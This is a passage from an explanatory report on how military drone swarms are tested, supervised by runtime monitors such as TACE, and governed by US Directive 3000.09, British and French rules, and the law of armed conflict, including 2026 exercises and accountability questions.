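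The shortcut makes the calculation manageable by discarding detail. For example, the model can show that three drones are avoiding something, but not whether two of them are about to hit each other. The researchers also fill their model with simulation data averaged over all the runs, so one rare, dangerous run might barely affect it. Even an exhaustive check of the model could therefore miss dangerous behaviour in the swarm itself.

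### Setting requirements for the whole group

Existing robot safety standards deal with individual robots and don't cover hazards that arise from a swarm's interactions. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process to fill this gap, again using the cloakroom as their example. It has six stages:

1. Identify the hazards that the whole swarm could create, such as blocking a path, and describe the place where it will work.
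2. Turn the hazards into measurable requirements for normal operation, for partial faults and for the worst acceptable case.
3. Decide which environments and faults to test, how often to repeat each test and what to measure.
4. Design the individual robots' rules, and test whether they produce the intended group behaviour.
5. Check that behaviour against each safety requirement by simulation, physical testing or a mathematical model, whichever suits it best.
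6. Put the software on the real system, record how reality differs from the tests and test again, with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

Developers add the evidence from each stage to a structured safety argument, and return to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

The second stage matters most for indirect control because it sets limits on results that no single drone controls. One cloakroom requirement is that fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery area at any time. An equivalent for the valley might be that no more than three drones gather over an object before a person has confirmed what it is, even if two drones have lost their radios.

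A precise requirement can still be impractical. The cloakroom swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision a day, and communication faults in 10% of the robots must raise that rate by less than 0.1%. If the swarm had almost one such collision a day without faults, a 0.1% rise would mean about one extra collision in 1,000 days, which no physical trial could realistically detect. The effect of the 10% limit on stationary robots also depends on the size of the swarm. In the later five-robot study, a single stationary robot is already 20% of the swarm.

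The researchers report checking all their requirements in a 3D simulator except the one that limits the swarm to places where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are. An army could give such devices to its own soldiers, but not to every civilian in a town. The researchers had also not yet worked through a complete example of their process, AERoS, so it is a sensible plan for gathering evidence but not yet a proven method.

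### From simulation to a full exercise

Testing the twelve drones would start with a simple simulation, which can run thousands of searches cheaply and measure how often the drones gather in the wrong place, split up or leave their area. It can miss failures that depend on details the programmers simplified. In the cloakroom study, each of the 1,000 simple runs lasted 200 simulated seconds, but the robots recognised every object correctly, and the items disappeared once delivered. A drone simulation with perfect recognition could not show what happens after a drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

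Next, developers run the drones' real software on simulated vehicles, sometimes using the actual onboard computers. This can reveal programming errors, slow calculations and messages that arrive in an unexpected order. The more detailed cloakroom simulator belongs at this stage because it ran the same code as the physical robots, with realistic physics and sensor noise. The researchers ran it only 10 times, and it would still miss any radio, camera or weather problem that nobody had modelled.

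The third stage mixes real and virtual aircraft, so two real drones could search the valley with ten simulated ones. DARPA did this in its CODE programme, which developed software for aircraft that must cooperate despite jamming. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017), written by the test system's designers, explains how the system lets virtual aircraft run the real software and creates artificial jamming in flight.

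When a virtual jammer is close enough, equipment on the real aircraft intercepts incoming messages before they reach the autonomy software. To imitate the loss of GPS, the equipment adds a growing error to the position it gives the software. Testers can measure how well the aircraft cooperate with missing messages and false positions, without disrupting anyone else's radio or navigation.

The test system used an aircraft's distance from the jammer to decide whether it had lost GPS, without accounting for hills and buildings. This shows how the software responds to jamming, but not whether the radio could resist it. The designers also planned to insert virtual targets after the aircraft's recognition software had processed its sensor data. That avoids generating realistic images in flight, but a virtual friendly lorry would test only how the swarm acts on an identification, not whether it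 identifies the lorry correctly.

Small outdoor flights expose a swarm to real wind, GPS errors and radio losses, but they are rare in published research. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarm control, verification or task management from five years of four robotics and control conferences. Only 8% (about 26 papers) included any outdoor experiments, and only 1% (about three) flew more than three aircraft. The survey did not cover journal articles or unpublished military trials.

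Indoor flights are a poor substitute for outdoor ones because cameras around the room usually track each drone precisely and a local Wi-Fi network carries the messages. Phillips's team had to redesign their collision monitor before it could work outdoors, because the original code was too slow on real drones and a centralised version was too unreliable with the drones' small radios. Even an outdoor test of eight drones in an open field reveals little about how fifty would behave over a town.

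The last stage is a full exercise with soldiers, vehicles, maintenance crews and many drones. Testers can measure how long people take to notice a problem, whether they understand the display and whether the swarm gets in anyone's way. The traffic jam at Fort Campbell and the idled Navy boats both appeared at this stage. But exercises are expensive, so armed forces repeat them only a few times, and too much changes between runs to isolate a cause easily. Actors or props usually stand in for the enemy and civilians, if they are included.

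### Keeping a live test safe

A swarm that might behave unpredictably is also dangerous to test. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments) to supervise autonomous aircraft on military test ranges. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

Before the flight, the test director sets the safety limits and the response to each violation. During the flight, a ground station creates a virtual world and sends it to the aircraft, whose autonomy software reacts to it. An onboard runtime monitor, the Watchdog, checks the aircraft's position and condition against the limits. If the aircraft breaks one, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and commands the autopilot directly, for example to fly to a safe place and circle. The test director can then end the test,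 resume it or repeat it under different conditions. A human pilot can also take over through the aircraft's ordinary radio link.

Testers at Edwards Air Force Base in California put the Watchdog and the autonomy software on separate processors. They flew ten scenarios with small, hand-launched Lynx aircraft. In one, two aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close. The Watchdogs diverted both from the target to different circling points. Other scenarios covered lost radio links, forbidden areas and limits on an aircraft's movements, such as its bank angle.

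Thuloweit (2019), in *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*, reports that TACE was flight-tested at the base on 26–28 February. According to SAE's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system*, TACE showed in three days of flights that it could redirect a Lynx approaching a virtual border. Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* describes TACE's later role in an Air Force programme that quickly evaluates new autonomy software.

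These results are stronger evidence for the Watchdog than for the software it supervised, because the developers used a stand-in autonomy program through the end of the Edwards scenarios. Lutz and colleagues judged the tests successful enough to rate TACE at level 6 on a nine-level scale of technical maturity, but they give no figures for reaction times, false alarms or missed violations.

Testers also need to count interventions when they score a supervised test. If the Watchdog intervenes 12 times in 100 flights and no aircraft crashes, the test range has a perfect safety record, but the autonomy software broke a limit 12 times. Those interventions are more relevant than the lack of crashes if the army then deploys the swarm without a Watchdog.

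### What 140 successes prove

Suppose a swarm has a chance p of failing in each trial. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with those successes, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 140 independent successes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/140, or about 2.1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were higher than 2.1%, the chance of 140 straight successes would have been less than 5%.

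Establishing a low failure rate therefore takes a lot of testing. In Scharre's example, a rate of one attack on friendly forces in 10,000 encounters seemed too high for a large air campaign. Showing that a swarm has a lower rate would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more than eight years at ten trials a day.

The result also depends on what counts as a trial. The 140 successes of the collision monitor that Phillips and colleagues tested may not have been separate events, and their eight-drone swarm made only six flights. If the question is how often a whole swarm flight goes wrong, those six flights might be the right number. Six successes give an upper bound of about 39%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 50%, because it is inaccurate for small numbers.)

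Trials are even weaker evidence when they share conditions. A team that completes 20 successful trials on each of seven days has had only seven chances, not 140, to encounter weather that makes every trial fail. The team could have missed such weather even if it occurs on as many as 35% of days. It could also have missed the effects of a crowded radio band if the band happened to be quiet that week.

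Shared software is a worse problem for testing, because every drone may run the same version. Even 10,000 flights on one range would not reveal a fault like the one that hit the F-22s when they crossed the International Date Line. Successful trials of old software also don't automatically count as evidence for new software. A team that fixes a fault after trial 140 has to decide how much of its earlier evidence still applies.

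The rule of three also applies to simulations, but it only limits how often the swarm is likely to fail in the simulator. A thousand simple runs without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and ten detailed runs without a failure would give 26%. Neither figure accounts for errors in the simulator.

### Three military events in 2026

Published accounts of three recent events give the number of drones but few other results that would help in judging safety.

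| Event | Drones | Failures | Jamming | Friendly forces | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge, Florida, January | Three or four | No figures | Not reported | Not reported as part of the test | Not reported |
| Army Warfighting Experiment, England | Up to six at once | No figures | Discussed as a threat, no test reported | AI training to tell friend from enemy, no error rates | Not reported |
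| US Army demonstration, Germany, November | 18 | No figures | Not reported | Not reported as part of the test | Not reported |

Nathan Ecelbarger's US National Drone Association helped run Swarm Forge, the live-fire demonstration at Camp Blanding described earlier. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that "restrictions and red tape" prevent such testing at many American bases. He also said that troops would work out in the field, not on paper, how to use swarms of hundreds of drones. He is right that paper studies are not enough, but field trials will answer safety questions only if someone records the failures as well as the hits.

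The British experiment on Salisbury Plain comes closest to a test. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States launching up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises, to search woodland in almost continuous rain. The experiment ended with assessed missions meant to test the operators and find the technical limits, but the department doesn't report the scores or the limits.

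The soldiers improved the recognition software during the experiment by repeatedly confirming or correcting its identifications. An Australian defence scientist praised the ability to retrain models in the field and exchange them between allies. Retraining is useful in a war, when the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage, but it makes test results harder to interpret, because a successful test may be weak evidence of how a later version will perform. If the allies share a faulty model, all three armies could make the same recognition errors.

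The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that participants spent two of the experiment's three weeks preparing and planning, and that the three nations took turns flying missions in the third. Much of the work concerned sharing data and agreeing on what the swarms were allowed to do. The army plans to combine real and virtual drones at next year's experiment to imitate the size of a combat swarm, much as DARPA's CODE tests did.

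The demonstration in Germany took place at the Grafenwoehr training area on 12 November. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), one drone dropped smoke on the target, and then other drones, launched from an uncrewed ground vehicle, attacked the target autonomously. TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze* (2026) reports that 18 drones attacked. It is unclear whether the smoke made the attack easier by marking the target or harder by hiding it.

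It is also unclear whether the 18 drones were a swarm. According to GSMinfo's *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера й запускає рій* (2026), a Ukrainian report, the US Army has not explained whether the drones interacted or carried out separate tasks prepared in advance. GSMinfo also found no information on resistance to jamming or on attacks against moving targets.

Even if all 18 drones hit the target, this would be weak evidence of reliability. It would give an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate if each drone's flight counted as an independent trial, but would rule out only failure rates above 95% if the whole swarm attack counted as one trial.

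### Demonstrations and tests designed to find failures

The organisers of a demonstration want to show that a system can do something, so they have good reason to choose suitable weather, clear targets and a rehearsed plan. One success is enough to show that the task is possible. This can help an army decide what to develop or buy, which was a reasonable purpose for the German event. The Army wanted to know whether cheap commercial technology could extend its units' reach.

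In a test designed to find failures, the testers in the valley would write down in advance what counts as a failure, then put a friendly lorry, a bus and a burnt-out wreck among the targets. They would cut some drones' radios, give one drone a false position and send an abort halfway through the attack. They would count every attempt, including cancelled launches, and repeat the test on different days and in different places. Someone outside the development team would choose some of the surprises, because developers tend to test for problems they have already thought of.

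A separate team playing the enemy would be particularly valuable. Scheidt and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone is inadequate because a real opponent can watch how the system behaves and invent a response the testers never sampled. If the opposing team noticed that circling drones attract others, it could build a few cheap decoys and test how much of the swarm they drew away, or whether they could lure the drones towards a friendly position.

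Such a team might make the swarm fail in half its trials, but that wouldn't mean half of real missions would fail, because the team was looking for weaknesses. To estimate the usual failure rate, testers would need a second set of trials resembling ordinary missions, with realistic numbers of civilian and friendly vehicles. The first set would show the designers what to fix, and the second would help a commander judge whether the repaired swarm was safe enough to use.

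## What do governments require before a swarm is used?

The United States requires its armed forces to test autonomous weapons realistically, including for emergent behaviour. Senior officials must also approve some of these weapons. Every country must obey the law of armed conflict when it uses swarms, as with any other weapon. But there appears to be no public test standard specifically for swarms and no treaty specifically for autonomous weapons, so each government largely decides for itself how much testing is enough.

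### What the American directive covers

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which include attacks that hit the right target but cause "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The causes of failure it lists include jamming, human error and unanticipated situations, so a swarm can fail even if every drone works properly.

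The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once it is activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. For example, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

In the valley, the drones are a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator marks one missile launcher for them to attack, even if they decide among themselves when each of them attacks. They become an autonomous weapon if the operator tells them to attack any launcher they find. The Camp Blanding demonstration seems to have been semi-autonomous, because the operator assigned the targets.

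The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't cover how drones coordinate. If the operator marks a launcher beside a house and the drones' local rules determine how many of them attack it, the swarm would probably still count as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. One useful update would be to include how predictable the swarm's response is.

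The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so its testing rules do not cover a surveillance swarm, even though such a swarm could cause deaths by giving artillery the wrong coordinates.

### How much testing is enough?

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both go through realistic testing, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". This requirement is the most relevant to indirectly controlled swarms, but it sets no method, minimum number of trials or pass mark. A team could claim to have done the analysis after running ten simulations or ten million.

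Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The earlier version of the directive said "ensure", and Scharre, annotating the directive for the think tank CNAS (2023), called the new wording softer. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the area and time that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input.

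The new wording is also more realistic, but it leaves officials to decide what is sufficient. Under the directive, the Pentagon's research chief oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

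The Pentagon's AI safeguards depend largely on the people who apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

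The survey suggests that the Pentagon may struggle to do the monitoring that Directive 3000.09 requires. It doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, because it measured compliance with a separate memo from 2021, and some of the projects were at an early stage or were not weapons.

### Senior review and its exceptions

The Pentagon requires most autonomous weapons to be approved twice, before formal development and before fielding. Three senior officials decide each time, including the Pentagon's policy chief and the second-highest US military officer. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there is a suitable plan for testing, and that the military can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

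Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are some defensive weapons that an operator supervises and that attack objects rather than people, such as a system that protects a base against a sudden mass attack. A swarm of interceptor drones could qualify for the second exemption, even though misidentification is a serious danger in that role. One Ukrainian crew destroyed a friendly Switchblade. Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests.

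The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Officials may have interpreted the rule narrowly, or the military may not have proposed a weapon that needed the review.

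The directive also leaves a gap before fielding, which it defines as operational use, excluding tests, exercises and experiments. The final review may not have happened by the time of an exercise, so people nearby, like the captain thrown from his towboat in California, depend on the organisers' safety rules.

The Pentagon's newer plans could put more weight on how systems perform in use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from the leaders of Project Agincourt, an effort to adopt autonomous systems faster. They write that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in large numbers. Combat performance is valuable evidence, but the 2023 directive requires testing before a weapon reaches combat.

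A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 speeds up approvals for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing each system within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Going from one interceptor to twenty that react to one another should count as a material change, even if each aircraft is identical to the one that passed the review.

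### When does a swarm need retesting?

The directive requires new tests when a weapon changes after its initial operational testing. Testers must check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features and identify any new "operating states". The Pentagon's operational test office can order further tests of each new state. A change in how the system moves between states may require a test of the whole system.

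This works fairly well for a playbook. Adding a play called "surround" gives the swarm a new state, and testers can examine both the play and the switch into it from "search". It is less clear what happens when an operator changes a number, such as a gain or the group size. The flights near Bordeaux and the related simulations showed that such a change can reorganise a flock even when the software stays the same.

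The directive doesn't say whether such changes require a new senior review. It requires one if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, but it doesn't mention group size. To deal with this, testers could approve a range, such as 8 to 15 drones with a gain of 0.3 to 0.4, and have the software reject anything outside it.

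Field retraining, as on Salisbury Plain, is a harder case. If an American unit retrained a fielded weapon this way, the directive would require checks on the new version, which could take longer than the retraining.

### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that his order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, also requires yearly reviews and seeks to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had still not published a new version in late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. It is therefore unclear whether the passage on emergent behaviour will be kept.

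Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to a hurried revision in a letter to Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American and allied troops if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Senator Gallego's office (2026) lists his questions, including how the new directive will prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon has studied the possibility of an enemy deliberately causing an accident. For example, an enemy could harm an allied village and damage the alliance by luring a swarm towards the village.

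Congress may set its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved detailed provisions on autonomous weapons, while the House version left more to the Pentagon. Neither version was certain to become law.

### British and French rules

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers military AI in general, including unarmed surveillance swarms that use AI. The American directive covers armed systems whether or not they use AI. A swarm that follows a fixed flocking equation might fit the American definition more easily than the British one, because the equation isn't learned from data. British policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human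 involvement", but how much involvement a large swarm needs is open to argument.

In 2021, France's defence ethics committee advised the government to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones if commanders kept control. This would allow a swarm that manages its own spacing and routes, but the opinion doesn't set a standard for testing one.

### The law of armed conflict

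*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) summarises the three main legal duties for an attack. Distinction means telling civilians from combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution means doing what is feasible to protect civilians.

None of these requires a commander to predict each drone's path, but a commander does need a reasonable estimate of what the swarm could attack and how much harm it might do. Suppose each warhead that reaches the launcher beside the house has an independent 5% chance of injuring a civilian. The overall chance of an injury is then 5% if one drone attacks, about 26% if six do, and about 46% if all twelve do. A commander who knows only that "some" drones will attack cannot judge proportionality properly. If tests show that the software reliably stops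 after three, the chance is at most about 14%, which the commander can weigh against the military advantage of destroying the launcher.

Precaution includes cancelling an attack when it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. An abort order that does not reach some of the drones cancels only part of the attack, so time limits and expiring approvals have a legal purpose as well as a technical one.

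Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review. Lawyers need test results for these reviews. A review based on trials in an empty desert might support using a swarm against ships at sea but give almost no basis for judging its use in a town.

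Frequent updates make weapons reviews harder. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), which discusses how to improve these reviews, treats it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. Reviewers could approve a swarm for stated places, targets and settings, then review it again only when a change takes it outside those limits. That would save time, provided someone has tested where the limits should be.

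### Is existing law enough?

The case for relying on existing law is reasonable. The law already forbids attacks that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, whatever technology is used. A swarm confined to a small patch of sea might be quite safe even if its movements are hard to predict, but a broad ban could prohibit it along with much more dangerous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a specific ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Its 2021 position defines unpredictable autonomous weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the latest treaty talks, urged states to preserve meaningful human control over force. According to Associated Press' *Nations agree to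 extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable trajectory.

Artillery is perhaps a better comparison. Nobody can predict exactly where a shell will land, but gunners know from long testing how widely their shells scatter. A commander needs similar knowledge about a swarm, which may be very hard to get under emergent control. The two sides might therefore agree about many individual weapons, but they disagree about whether each government can be trusted to judge its own evidence, usually in secret.

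According to a Washington Post report relayed by UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a draft text from September 2026 would have required weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably". It would also have required a person to check AI-selected targets before an attack. American and Russian diplomats reportedly had both requirements removed. The Post relied on unnamed sources, and neither government answered its questions.

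The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members held a review conference in Geneva in November. They agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

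Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the result. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, which might include those with the largest swarms.

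### Which accidents must the military investigate?

The US military sorts accidents into classes by injury and cost, and investigates the most serious class most thoroughly. The table uses the cost thresholds that took effect in October 2019 and a hypothetical price of $2,000 per drone. The Pentagon revises the thresholds from time to time.

| Class | Minimum cost of damage | Number of $2,000 drones |
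|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million | 1,250 |
| B | $600,000 | 300 |
| C | $60,000 | 30 |
| D | $25,000 | 13 |

A death or permanent total disability puts an accident in Class A whatever the damage costs. The destruction of a crewed aircraft generally does too, but the services classify the loss of a small drone by its cost. If all twelve drones in the valley collided and nobody was hurt, the $24,000 loss would fall just below the lowest threshold. A unit might still record the collision under local rules, but a broken motor on a single expensive drone could receive far more attention.

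When drones fail separately, it is sensible to decide whether to investigate an accident by how much it cost. In a swarm, however, a cheap collision might reveal a fault that would later send fifty armed drones to the wrong place. The military could therefore also investigate whenever several drones fail together, leave their area or attack something the operator did not select.

American policy treats friendly fire separately and calls for a legal investigation regardless of the cost of the equipment. But the public may learn little from any of these inquiries. Military safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak openly, and usually keep those statements private. Directive 3000.09 requires data collection after testing but does not require publication.

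### Who answers for an unforeseen attack?

Suppose the twelve drones destroy a friendly lorry because one mistakes it for a launcher and the others copy it when it starts circling. The operator did not choose the lorry, the commander had approved a search of the valley, and each engineer can show that a single drone passed its tests. It could therefore be unclear who is accountable. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has raised this concern.

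A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is found guilty. Individual criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness. A commander can be guilty of failing to control subordinates who commit crimes, but this doesn't extend to drones, which are equipment and cannot commit crimes.

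Fault would then lie in the decisions people made before the attack. A commander may be at fault for launching the drones despite knowing that they copied one another and that friendly vehicles used the road, even if the commander didn't foresee that drone 7 would misidentify this lorry. If the testers had found the copying fault and kept it from the commander, more of the blame would belong to them. If nobody had tested more than one drone at a time, more of the blame would belong to whoever approved the swarm based on those tests.

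Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care, and holds personnel responsible for the use of AI. Trump's memorandum also holds commanders personally accountable, but Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises this provision alongside duties such as preventing unauthorised surveillance. The provision does not specify how to divide the blame for an accident.

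Manufacturers may escape liability in American courts if the government approved a reasonably detailed design, they followed it, and they warned the government of dangers they knew about. This gives companies a reason to disclose faults they have found, but a weaker reason to look for new ones. A contract could correct this by requiring tests with the full number of drones and making the company keep records of all runs, including failed ones.
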